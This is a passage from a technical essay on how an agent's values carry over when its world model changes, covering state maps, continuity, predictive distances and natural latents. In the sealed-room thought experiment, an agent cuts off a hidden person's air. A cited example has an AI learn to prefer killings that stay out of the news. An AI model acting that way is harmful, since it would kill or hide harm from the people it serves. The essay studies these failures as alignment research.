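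The staircase is a lack of smoothness across the states of one model, which is compatible with continuity across models. But maps that send each new state to a single old state can also break that continuity. Only finitely many such maps exist between two finite sets of states, so as the new model changes gradually, the map must either stay the same or jump.

### Why the best match can jump

The central cell shows how such a jump can arise. If φ had to send it to a single old cell while the other four cells kept their partners, the choice would be between old cells 2 and 3. With the best φ⁻¹ for each, both options score 7.27 because they are mirror images. A slight asymmetry in the new corridor could then determine which one scores better. With old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the central cell's utility would jump between 1 and 2. Splitting the cell evenly between the two old cells avoids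 the jump and gives a better score.

Splitting does not always help. Suppose an agent's world consists of two rooms, and its actions are to stay or to go to the other room. If the sensors can't distinguish the rooms, there are two ways to match the model with a renamed copy of itself, and both score a perfect 0. De Blanc's first requirement is that only structure should determine the map. Since the structure favours neither match, the map would have to split each room evenly between the two rooms of the copy. But an even split is not an isomorphism, so it violates his second requirement. The two requirements conflict whenever a model has a symmetry of this kind. The even split also scores worse on De Blanc's measure, at least 8 ln 2 (about 5.5), because it makes staying and leaving indistinguishable. The program would probably settle on one of the two perfect matches, depending on its random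 starting point.

Now suppose the rooms differ slightly. The agent has two independent yes/no sensors. In room A, they read "yes" with probabilities

(0.5 + 0.1 cos t, 0.5 + 0.1 sin t),

and in room B with probabilities (0.5 − 0.1 cos t, 0.5 − 0.1 sin t). The labels A and B are only for the reader, and are not part of the model. As t changes, the two pairs of probabilities move around a circle and always stay opposite each other.

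Suppose the old model has t = 0, with utility 1 for room A and 0 for room B. If the new model has a small t, the best map matches A with A and B with B. As t approaches π, room A's sensors come to resemble those of the old room B, so the best map matches A with B. At t = π/2, the two maps tie, each with a score of about 0.16.

The best map cannot change gradually from one match to the other. For every t, at least one of the two matches scores 0.17 or less, so the best map does too. Each term of its score is then at most 0.17, so an agent that stays in a room must remain there with probability at least 0.84 in the simulation. This is possible only if φ sends the two new rooms to old room A with probabilities that differ by at least 0.68. The difference between the rooms' translated utilities is therefore never between −0.68 and 0.68. Since it is 1 at t = 0 and −1 at t = π, it must jump at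 some t from at least 0.68 to at most −0.68.

The jump remains if 0.1 is replaced by a smaller number. With 0.001, all the models on the circle are very nearly isomorphic, and the best map is always very nearly one of the two matches. De Blanc's third requirement is that the map between nearly isomorphic models should nearly be an isomorphism. The best map meets this requirement, in this sense, everywhere on the circle, but that doesn't guarantee continuous values, because two very different maps can both be nearly isomorphisms.

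### Two rooms that exchange places

Any translation that ignores names and keeps a preference between the rooms all the way round must jump somewhere, whatever procedure produces it.

Let g(t) be the utility of room A minus the utility of room B in the model at t. If the translation is continuous, and the distance between models changes continuously with t, then g is continuous. At t = π, the rooms have swapped the sensor probabilities they had at t = 0. Actions work the same way in both rooms, so the two models are identical except for the room labels. The translation doesn't depend on labels, so it must swap the rooms' utilities too, which gives g(π) = −g(0). If the agent preferred one room at the start, g changes sign between t = 0 and t = π. Since g is continuous, it must be zero at some t in between, and in that model the agent values both rooms equally.

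The rooms' sensor probabilities stay 0.2 apart in the plane throughout the change, so the indifference does not reflect any loss of the distinction the agent originally cared about.

The table compares three rules. The first gives a room utility 1 if its first sensor reads "yes" with probability 0.6, utility 0 if that probability is 0.4, and proportional values in between. The second uses the best one-to-one match with the old model. The third follows each room as t changes and keeps its original utility.

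| t | Room A's sensor probabilities | Proportional rule: A, B | Best match: A, B | Following the rooms: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| π/4 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.85, 0.15 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| π/2 | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.5, 0.5 | tie | 1, 0 |
| 3π/4 | (0.43, 0.57) | 0.15, 0.85 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| π | (0.40, 0.50) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The proportional rule is continuous and does not depend on names, and it makes the agent indifferent between the rooms at t = π/2. The agent's choice of room still switches abruptly there, but near that point the agent would give up very little to reach the room it prefers.

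The argument fails with only one sensor. Two rooms on a line can swap places only by meeting at a point, where they are identical, so it is reasonable to give them equal values.

Researchers who train neural networks on unordered sets have found the same obstacle. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, prove that every rule for writing a set of two or more points as an ordered list has a discontinuity if the points have at least two coordinates. Their proof also rotates two opposite points through half a turn, but according to *Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning* (2020), any smooth path that exchanges two elements will do. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023), in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, prove that each such rule is discontinuous at uncountably many sets.

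Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) show in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that averaging over several orderings can restore continuity. An equally weighted average preserves continuity only if it includes every ordering. For the two rooms, this would mean splitting both evenly at every t, which leaves the agent indifferent everywhere. But if the weights can vary with the points, far fewer orderings are enough. The proportional rule uses such weights, giving the original match a weight of (1 + cos t)/2.

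In one experiment, Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into unordered sets of 100 points. A network that sorted the points by one coordinate classified 85.6% of the images correctly, and weighted averages over 25 sampled orderings raised this to as much as 88.7%. Digit classification needs only an answer that is the same for every ordering, but an agent that wants to be in a particular room has to distinguish the rooms, and averaging can blur that distinction.

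### Following the states along the path

The third rule in the table is continuous and never leaves the agent indifferent. Each time the model changes slightly, every new room has an obvious counterpart in the previous model, and the agent gives the room its counterpart's utility.

But the result depends on how the agent reached its model. Suppose two agents start at t = 0 and both value room A. One increases t to π/2, where room A has sensor probabilities of (0.5, 0.6) and room B has (0.5, 0.4). The other decreases t to −π/2, where these probabilities are swapped. Both agents now have the same model apart from the rooms' names, but the first wants to be in the room with (0.5, 0.6) and the second in the room with (0.5, 0.4). An agent that follows the rooms from t = 0 to t = π returns to its original model with the utilities of the two rooms exchanged, and must continue to t = 2π to restore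 them.

De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a utility function on one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. Each model would then have one fixed utility function, whatever route the agent took to reach it. If the translation ignores names, the two-room argument applies to it.

Dependence on the path may be acceptable if the path contains real information. If the sensors drift slowly while the agent moves between two actual rooms, following the rooms is correct, and a translation based only on the first and last models would be wrong. The evidence that leads an agent to a new model also often shows how the new states relate to the old ones. For example, special relativity introduced both a maximum speed and a rule for combining velocities, and the rule helped physicists relate the new description of motion to the old one. An agent that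 records such links doesn't have to reconstruct the map from the structure of the two models alone.

If t instead represents the agent's changing opinion about a fixed environment, the order in which evidence arrives may determine whether t rises or falls. Two agents with the same total evidence could then end up with opposite goals.

Zhang and colleagues also solve their problem by keeping track of the order. Their network records how it sorted the points and reverses the sorting at the end, so after half a turn the list of points is different even though the set is the same. It reconstructed rotating polygons almost perfectly, while networks without this record did no better than random guessing on polygons with 16 or more corners. The input to that task included the original order, but a value translation has the equivalent information only if the agent stores it.

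### A comparison with social choice

Economists have studied a related conflict between continuity and indifference to names. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, asked how a society can combine individual preferences into a collective one. *Topological Social Choice* (Lauwers, 1999) lists the three conditions used in this approach. Small changes in individual preferences should change the collective preference only slightly. Exchanging preferences among people should leave the collective preference unchanged, a condition called anonymity. If everyone has the same preference, society should adopt it.

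Suppose each person's preference is a direction in the plane. No rule for combining these preferences is continuous, anonymous (treating everyone alike) and consistent with unanimous agreement. Averaging the angles is anonymous but discontinuous. If two people choose 1° and 359°, which are almost the same direction, the average is 180°, the opposite direction. Always adopting the first person's direction is continuous but not anonymous. Choosing a fixed direction in advance is continuous and anonymous, but the result can differ from a direction everyone chose.

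The options for the two rooms are similar. Choosing the best match is discontinuous, and following the rooms makes their identities matter, much as a dictatorship makes it matter who holds which preference. But the theorems don't apply directly, because a social choice rule combines several preferences into one, while a value translation assigns a utility function to each model.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1983) shows that, under some technical assumptions, a rule that meets all three conditions exists for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is *contractible*. A contractible space can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, which is possible for a disc but not for a circle.

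*Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1983) contains the closest parallel to the two rooms. Plain numerical utilities cause no difficulty, because one can average them. The difficulty arises if we rescale each person's utilities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Complete indifference, with 0 for every option, then becomes an isolated point that no continuous path can reach from any other preference. Chichilnisky proves that no rule for these rescaled utilities satisfies all three conditions, for any finite number of options from three up.

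Rescaling has the same effect on the two rooms. It leaves only three possible utilities, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), each isolated from the others. The proportional rule needs the utilities in between, so it is no longer available. The only continuous translation that ignores names leaves the agent indifferent at every t. A designer who measures changes in values with a distance like STARC's, which also rescales utilities, faces the same difficulty.

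Lauwers notes that the continuity condition is controversial in social choice, and that every rule satisfies it when preferences are discrete and easy to tell apart. But the obstacle can reappear in finite settings. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) replaces continuity with a monotonicity condition suited to finite sets of options. It proves that if a space built from the permitted preferences has a connected part that is not contractible, no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can meet this condition. For value translation, this suggests that restricting the agent to a finite list of models may satisfy the definition of continuity without removing the underlying conflict.

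The usual solution in social choice is to restrict the permitted preferences. For example, removing a single point from a circle makes it contractible. A designer could restrict the models in the same way. Suppose the designer knows that the first sensor will always be more likely to read "yes" in the valued room than in the other. This excludes the model at t = π/2, where the sensor is equally likely to read "yes" in both rooms, and the remaining models form an arc instead of a loop. The translation can then assign utility 1 to the room where the first sensor is more likely to read "yes" and 0 to the other. This translation is continuous on the whole arc, doesn't depend on the rooms' names, and never makes the agent indifferent.

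## Comparing what the models predict

So far, the corridors and rooms have differed in a single number, p or t, so it was easy to measure how different they were. When an agent adopts an unrelated model, the old and new models don't differ in a single number. But the agent keeps the same actions and sensors, so a designer can still compare the two models by what they predict the agent will observe.

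### The case for using predictions alone

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe a system by an infinite table. Each row is a history of actions and readings so far, and each column is a *test*, a sequence of further actions with the readings that might follow. Each entry is the probability of getting those readings if the agent takes those actions after that history. They regard this table as the system itself, and a model as anything that can generate the table. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), someone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about the system's state.

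If the agent starts at the left end of the old corridor, the table has exactly four different rows, because every history leaves the agent in one of four cells and each cell gives different predictions. The new corridor's table has five. The tests therefore show how many cells there are, even though the sensors can't tell the middle cells apart.

The table leaves out how a model describes those cells. Renaming the cells doesn't change the table, so a distance between tables automatically satisfies de Blanc's demand that names make no difference. Splitting a cell into north and south halves doesn't change the table either, if both halves look the same and lead to the same places. The models can also be of different types. Singh and colleagues cite a system that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce, although the predictions for three tests determine all the others. A predictive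 distance could handle such a system, unlike de Blanc's maps between states.

Measuring the distance between models by their predictions also relates that distance to the agent's reasons for changing its model. If two models predict nearly the same readings, the agent's observations can give it little reason to prefer one to the other, so it seems sensible that its values should not depend much on which one it adopts.

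### Divergence, total variation and discounting

A model and a policy together determine the probability of every history. Let P and Q be the probability distributions over histories that two models give under the same policy. De Blanc used the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) to compare columns of probabilities, but it can also compare distributions over whole histories. It is then the average of log(P(h)/Q(h)) over histories h drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

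The divergence is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the models and violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the agent always goes right in the four-cell corridor, with perfect sensors. In the first model the agent never slips, so it is certain to read "right end" at step 3. In the second model each step fails with probability 1/2, so the same history has a probability of 1/8. The divergence from the first model to the second is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the second model allows histories that the first rules out. To see the triangle inequality fail, consider a single yes/no sensor that reads "yes" with probability 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 in three different models. The divergence is 0.020 nats from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.023 from 0.6 to 0.7, but 0.087 from 0.5 to 0.7, which is more than the other two combined.

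Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of histories. It never exceeds 1. It is a metric on probability distributions but only a pseudometric on models, because two different models can assign the same probability to every set of histories.

Total variation is too sensitive over infinite histories. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016) shows that an arbitrarily small change in a model's probabilities can produce a total variation of 1. Suppose a light flashes at each step with probability 0.5 in one model and 0.501 in another. The proportion of flashes over a long enough run reveals which model is correct, so the total variation is 1. The same holds for any two different flash probabilities, so all these models are isolated from one another and the continuity requirement rules nothing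 out.

Discounting solves this problem. Let TVₖ be the total variation between histories up to step k. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) notes that such a distance never decreases as the histories get longer. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the discounted distance is

0.1 × (TV₀ + 0.9·TV₁ + 0.9²·TV₂ + …)

For the two lights, TVₖ is at most 0.001 × (k + 1), so the discounted distance is at most 0.01. Models whose flash probabilities converge now also converge under the distance. *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes* (2018) uses a similar discount but lets the two processes make different choices when matching their behaviour. That would be wrong here, because an agent's actions mean the same in both models and the comparison has to use the same policy in each.

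Discounting also makes the distance easier to compute. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the undiscounted distance between two hidden-state models exceeds a given threshold. With the discount, everything from step 44 onwards contributes less than 0.01, so a finite calculation gives a good approximation. The calculation may still be very long, since three possible readings at each of 44 steps give about 10²¹ sequences.

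A small predictive distance guarantees similar values when goals are defined on observations. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) considers agents that observe a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It proves that a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the histories the policy produces in them. The discounted distance also gives a bound, because it weights steps the same way the value does. Neither bound applies to utilities that depend on hidden states.

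### Pinsker's inequality and its missing converse

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation above by √(D(P‖Q)/2), so if the divergence between a sequence of models and a limit shrinks to zero, the total variation does too. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, explain that no general converse exists, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large divergence.

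The corridors with an extra cell illustrate this. When the agent goes right from cell 3, it lands in the extra cell with probability p. Under "always go right", the total variation between this corridor and the old one is exactly p, because the models differ only in the probability of reading "middle" at step 3. The divergence from the old corridor to the new one is −ln(1 − p), which also shrinks to zero with p. But the divergence from the new corridor to the old one is infinite for every p above zero, because "middle" at step 3 has probability zero in the old model. If closeness were measured in that direction, these corridors would never approach the old one, so even the jump rule would count as continuous there.

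A converse does hold if every outcome has probability at least m > 0 under Q. Sason and Verdú prove that the divergence is then at most ln(1 + 2v²/m), where v is the total variation. Suppose the sensor gives each of the two wrong readings with probability 0.005. At p = 1, the bound for the reading at step 3 is 5.96 nats, and the true divergence is 5.21. At p = 0.01, the bound is 0.038 and the divergence from the new corridor to the old one is 0.006. Sensor noise therefore removes the difference in convergence between the two directions. But the bound gets weaker for longer histories, because a sequence of n readings can have a probability as low as 0.005ⁿ.

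### How far apart are the two corridors?

The table compares the four-cell and five-cell corridors under several policies, all starting from the left end. The divergences are measured from the old corridor to the new one, over infinite histories.

| Policy | Divergence, perfect sensors | Total variation, perfect sensors | Discounted distance, perfect sensors | Divergence, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
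| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go right | infinite | 1 | 0.729 | 5.2 nats |
| Three steps right, then alternate left and right | infinite | 1 | 0.729 | infinite |
| Choose left or right at random | infinite | 1 | 0.386 | infinite |

Under "always go right", the predictions differ only at step 3. With perfect sensors, that reading shows which model is correct. With noisy sensors, a correct reading has probability 0.99, so the divergence is 0.985 × ln(0.99/0.005), or 5.2 nats (7.5 bits), and the total variation is 0.985. A reading of "right end" at step 3 multiplies the odds in favour of the old corridor by 198.

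Alternating left and right after the third step produces a new disagreement at every second step. Each one adds 5.2 nats, so the total divergence is infinite despite the noise. An agent that always goes left stays at the left end in both corridors and never learns that they differ.

### The worst policy or an average

A designer who wants a single distance between models has to combine the results for different policies. One way is to use the worst policy, the one with the largest discounted distance. For the corridors this gives 0.729, because no policy can reveal the difference before step 3. The result is still a pseudometric, and it bounds the disagreement under every policy. However, it also counts differences that the agent might never encounter. If two models differ only in what lies behind a door with a 20-digit code, the worst policy enters the correct code immediately, so the distance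 is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

Averaging over policies reduces the effect of such unusual plans, but the result depends on how the policies are weighted. If the agent enters digits at random, the distance between the models with the locked door is on the order of 10⁻²⁰. An average over random policies therefore gives more weight to differences that the agent would come across by accident. That may be a poor guide for an agent that plans, because it might know the code and go straight to the door.

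A designer could also compare the models using only the agent's current policy. Leike and colleagues prove that, for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the environments it still considers plausible come to predict the same results for its own policy. They may still differ on everything else. If the agent always goes left, the distance between the two corridors stays at zero. Under the right-end goal, however, always going right is worth less in the new corridor than in the old one, so a comparison of values that includes this policy shows a difference even though the distance between the models is zero. The translation that de Blanc preferred would then be discontinuous. To avoid this, the comparison of models should cover at least the policies that the designer uses to compare values.

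*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that if two models predict the same one-step results from every state for one policy per action, they do so for all policies. In a corridor, "always go left" and "always go right" would be enough. This makes choosing policies easier only if the two models have the same states, because the comparison starts from every state. If they share only actions and readings, the comparison has to start from histories, and "always go left" reveals nothing.

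### Invariance and Chentsov's theorem

If a designer applies the same function to the readings of both models, neither the divergence nor the total variation can increase. This result is called the *data-processing inequality*. For example, a cruder sensor that reports only "left end" or "not left end" reduces the total variation under "always go right" from 1 to 0.

A *sufficient statistic* is a function of the data that keeps all the information that could help tell the models apart. Once its value is known, the remaining details have the same probabilities under every model. If the sensor also reported a random colour unrelated to the agent's position, a function that removed the colour would be a sufficient statistic, and both measures would stay the same.

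Chentsov's theorem uses this property to single out one way of measuring distance between models that vary smoothly with a parameter θ. The divergence between θ and a nearby value θ + Δ is approximately ½·I(θ)·Δ², where I(θ) is the *Fisher information*. The *Fisher metric* gives this small step a length of √I(θ)·Δ, and the length of a longer path is the sum of its small steps. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) explains that processing the data cannot increase the Fisher information, and that a sufficient statistic leaves it unchanged. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) describes the original result, that for finite sets of outcomes the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric with this invariance, apart from a constant factor. A Riemannian metric measures small steps by a generalised form of Pythagoras's theorem. Dowty uses the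 central limit theorem to prove a version for exponential families, a large class of standard distributions.

For the corridors with perfect sensors and the policy "always go right", the Fisher information about p is 1/(p(1 − p)). Adding up the small steps gives a distance of 2·arcsin(√p) from the old corridor, which is close to 2√p when p is small and reaches π at p = 1. This gives some theoretical support for measuring these corridors by √p, which may have looked arbitrary earlier. The square-root rule for translating values met no Lipschitz bound when p itself was the distance, but it satisfies one with constant 1/2 under the Fisher metric.

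The theorem still leaves the designer with choices. Sufficient statistics also preserve total variation, which the theorem doesn't exclude because it isn't a Riemannian metric. For these corridors, total variation gives a distance of p. The same values are continuous under it as under the Fisher metric, but the Lipschitz bounds differ. The distance also depends on the policy. If the agent always goes left, the Fisher information about p is zero. If it goes right, observing n independent walks multiplies the Fisher information by n and the distance by √n.

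More importantly, the theorem assumes all the models assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes. Histories of actions and readings meet this condition as long as the agent's body stays the same, but hidden states don't, because each model has its own. The theorem therefore supports using a particular distance to compare predictions, but gives no reason to think predictions contain everything the agent values.

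### A person behind the wall

Suppose an agent's world model includes a flourishing person living in a sealed room. Nothing inside the room can affect the agent's sensors, whatever the agent does. A switch on the agent's side of the wall turns off the room's air supply and saves a little electricity. A second model is the same except that the room is empty. Both models predict the same sensor readings under every policy, so they are at distance zero under every measure in this section.

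Let the agent's utility be 1 while a flourishing person is in the room, plus 0.01 while the air supply is off. The table shows the value of two policies, assuming the person dies as soon as the air stops.

| Policy | Person in the room | Empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 0 |
| Turn off the air immediately | 0.109 | 0.009 |

The agent should leave the air on if someone is in the room and turn it off if the room is empty. But a continuous translation must give the same values to models at distance zero, so it must rank all policies the same way in both. An agent that switches from the model with a person to the model with an empty room would have to keep supplying air to the empty room, and one that switches the other way would have to cut off the person's air.

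The argument depends on the switch. If the agent could not affect the person, the person's wellbeing would add the same amount to the value of every policy, so it would do no harm if both models ranked the policies the same way.

The argument also holds if the wall is not perfectly soundproof. Suppose a sound from the person gets through the wall with probability ε at each step. The discounted distance between this model and the empty-room model is then at most 10ε. As ε shrinks, a continuous translation must bring the values in the occupied room closer to those in the empty one, so with good enough soundproofing the agent would turn off the air.

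Real cases can have the same structure. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* considers a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. By the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. The decision to launch the ship therefore depends on what happens to people the launchers can never observe. The essay argues that we should believe the colony will exist, because well-tested physical laws imply it. An agent could likewise adopt the model with a person in the room because it has simpler laws, even though both models make the same predictions. But a predictive distance would still prevent this new belief from changing the agent's values.

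#### Adding counterfactual observations

A designer could extend the comparison to what the agent would see in situations it cannot bring about. For example, one model predicts that the agent would see a person if someone cut a hole in the wall, and the other predicts an empty room, so the distance between the models is no longer zero.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, distinguish three levels of prediction: what one would observe passively, what one would observe after an intervention, and what one would have observed had things been different. Comparing all policies already covers interventions that consist of the agent's own actions, but the third level can reveal further differences between models. In a version of their example, an agent sets a switch to 0 or 1, and a lamp comes on if the setting matches a hidden coin flip. In a second model,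 the lamp ignores the switch and comes on at random half the time. Both models predict that the lamp will come on with probability one half, whatever the agent does. But choosing the opposite setting would always have changed the result in the first model and never in the second.

Ibeling and Icard prove that experiments determine such counterfactuals only in a *meager* (topologically negligible) set of models. Assumptions strong enough to derive the counterfactuals from experimental results in general are therefore statistically unverifiable. A designer can still include counterfactuals in the distance, since each model specifies its own, but comparing them is difficult when the models have different variables. Ibeling and Icard's models share a fixed list of variables, so an intervention means the same thing in all of them. Otherwise, "cut a hole in the wall" has a clear meaning only if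 both models contain the wall. If one model describes the world in terms of objects and the other in terms of fields, someone has to translate the intervention first. Counterfactuals about the agent's existing actions need no translation, but they can't reveal the person, because no available action produces a different reading.

#### Enlarging the sensors

Placing an imaginary camera in the room has a similar effect. By the data-processing inequality, extra sensors can never reduce the distance, because the original readings are a function of the larger set. But neither model specifies what the camera would show. The designer has to add that to both models, and so must decide which states of each contain a person. This decision is a large part of what the value translation was supposed to work out.

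A camera might not be enough either. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on hidden differences between things that look the same, such as whether a smile is genuine. A designer who kept adding sensors to detect these differences would eventually be reading the hidden states directly. The comparison would then need a common description of those states, and predictive distance would lose its main advantage.

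#### Accepting the result

One could instead deny that the two models differ in any way that matters. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that it is pointless to dispute whether the universe continues beyond what anyone can observe, since neither answer changes what we should expect to experience. This position has some merit for value translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. Sometimes the models differ only in notation, and an agent's values should not change because it has found a more convenient way to write down the same theory.

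The sealed room is different because the models make conflicting predictions about whether someone will die. Another commenter on the same essay imagines a person tortured for 50 years inside a box that then destroys all the evidence, and still considers this bad. *The Fabric of Real Things* argues that a statement can be meaningful, and true or false, even if no one could ever test it. *The Pointers Problem* gives an example of what can go wrong when observations are used in place of values. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they give low rankings to the ones where they notice mass graves. From these rankings, the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news.

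Accepting the result would also bring back the main drawback of utility over percepts, since the agent's ranking of policies could no longer depend on anything its observations leave undetermined. A predictive distance is reasonable for goals the agent can check with its sensors, like standing at the right end of the corridor. For goals about hidden states, the distance between models must also account for latent variables, which can differ even when the predictions agree.

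## When similar predictions come with different concepts

A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable in a model that helps explain what is observed. Many goals concern latent variables. If an agent wants a room to be at 20 degrees and then adopts a new model, its goal carries over only if the new model's variables determine the old model's temperature variable. Two models can make the same predictions without meeting this condition, but Wentworth and Lorell identify a kind of latent variable for which it always holds.

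### Latent variables that must carry over

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same environment. They could also be one agent before and after a change of model. Both models give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. An observable can be any variable that the models share, even if no instrument reads it, so X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell then define two conditions on a latent variable:

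- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent variable therefore explains everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Either of two separate regions is enough to estimate it precisely, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the frame shows it, but it doesn't explain why the edges of neighbouring patches line up, so it isn't a natural latent.

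Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines every latent variable that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, if X₁ and X₂ each reveal the colour, then the colour is something they have in common, and the mediating variable accounts for everything they have in common. So if Alice's latent variable Λ_A is natural and Bob's Λ_B satisfies mediation, there is a function f with Λ_A = f(Λ_B). This function is a state map of the kind de Blanc wanted, from the new model to the old one. A goal that gives utility u(Λ_A) in Alice's model becomes u(f(Λ_B)) in Bob's.

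The theorem also has an approximate version. Let H(Y | X) be the *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once X is known. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the number of bits that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known, which is zero if Λ satisfies mediation exactly. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof of the theorem in this language. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines her note exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The coin's bias explains everything the batches have in common, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the note. By a standard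 inequality, the best guess at a variable is wrong with probability at most half its remaining entropy in bits, so the best guess at the note from the bias is wrong with probability at most 0.029. If Carol's utility depends on her note and lies between 0 and 1, translating it into a function of the bias changes it by at most 0.029 on average.

Natural latents are also the only ones that are certain to carry over. Suppose Alice's latent variable satisfies mediation but X₂ does not determine it. Bob could then use X₂ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₂ is known, and Alice's variable would not be a function of his.

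This result covers de Blanc's agent, which wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, if its new model makes the same predictions about two parts of the region and explains what they have in common. It does not help with the person in the sealed room, whom the agent's sensors cannot detect. If the observables include the room's contents, the two models differ on them.

Assuming that the old and new models agree exactly on the observables is a strong premise, because an agent usually changes its model when the new one predicts better. For example, classical and quantum physics give slightly different predictions even for a gas at room temperature.

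### How a little noise removes an exact concept

The exact definition is sensitive to small changes in the predictions. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, so the result of the flip is a natural latent. Then let a second, independent flip replace the copy 1% of the time. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), X₁ still gives 0.955 bits of information about X₂, down from 1 bit. But the largest variable that can be determined with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone drops from 1 bit to 0. All four combinations of results are now possible, so someone who sees only X₁ can't be sure of anything about X₂.

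The size of this exactly shared variable is called the Gács–Körner common information. *On Common Information and Related Characteristics* (2006) notes that it depends only on which combinations have probability zero. A distance between models based on exact natural latents would therefore treat 1% noise like 50% noise and put both far from no noise. To avoid this, Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow small errors in both conditions, but they still assume that the two models make identical predictions about the observables.

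### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

Two models can make nearly the same predictions even though their natural latents do not contain nearly the same information. Wentworth shows this in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), where "nearly the same" predictions are those with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence relative to the size of the variables.

X₁ and X₂ are million-bit strings, such as the input and output of a communication channel. In Alice's model, X₂ is almost certainly a copy of X₁, but with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ the channel fails and the strings are independent. In Bob's model, the strings are almost certainly independent, but with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ the channel works and X₂ is a copy of X₁.

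The models diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to what the other predicts. This is small compared with the million bits in X₁. In Alice's model, the string X₁, which contains a million bits of information about the observables, is an approximate natural latent. It satisfies mediation exactly, and it nearly satisfies redundancy because the uncertainty about it given X₂ is about a million bits multiplied by 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁹ bits. In Bob's model, by contrast, the *empty latent*, a constant that carries no information, is an approximate natural latent. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and it nearly satisfies mediation because the strings share only about 10⁻⁹ bits of information.

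The same construction works for strings of n bits and a failure probability of 2⁻ᵐ. The divergence is then about m bits, the errors are about n × 2⁻ᵐ bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If n = 2^(m/2), the errors approach zero as m grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. So the difference can exceed any fixed multiple of the divergence, even for latents that are almost perfectly natural.

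The counterexample does not refute continuity, because continuity concerns what happens as the divergence shrinks to zero. Here the divergence is 50 bits, and it grows as the latents become more precise. An agent needs a great deal of evidence to move from even odds between the two models to near certainty in one of them, and seeing both strings once multiplies the odds by about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵.

A limited form of continuity does hold for strings of a fixed length. When Alice's latent variable is treated as a fixed function of the observables, its errors under Bob's model approach its errors under Alice's as his model approaches hers, because entropies of variables with finitely many values change continuously with the probabilities. So if each latent is nearly natural under its owner's model and the models are close enough, both latents are nearly natural under Bob's model, and by the theorem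 each nearly determines the other. But the models may have to be extremely close. For strings of a million bits, a divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats is small enough to keep the change in each error below about 0.02 bits.

### Choosing the concept with the least error

The argument for continuity holds only if both latents are nearly natural. If none of the available latents is nearly natural, an agent that picks the best one can change concepts abruptly.

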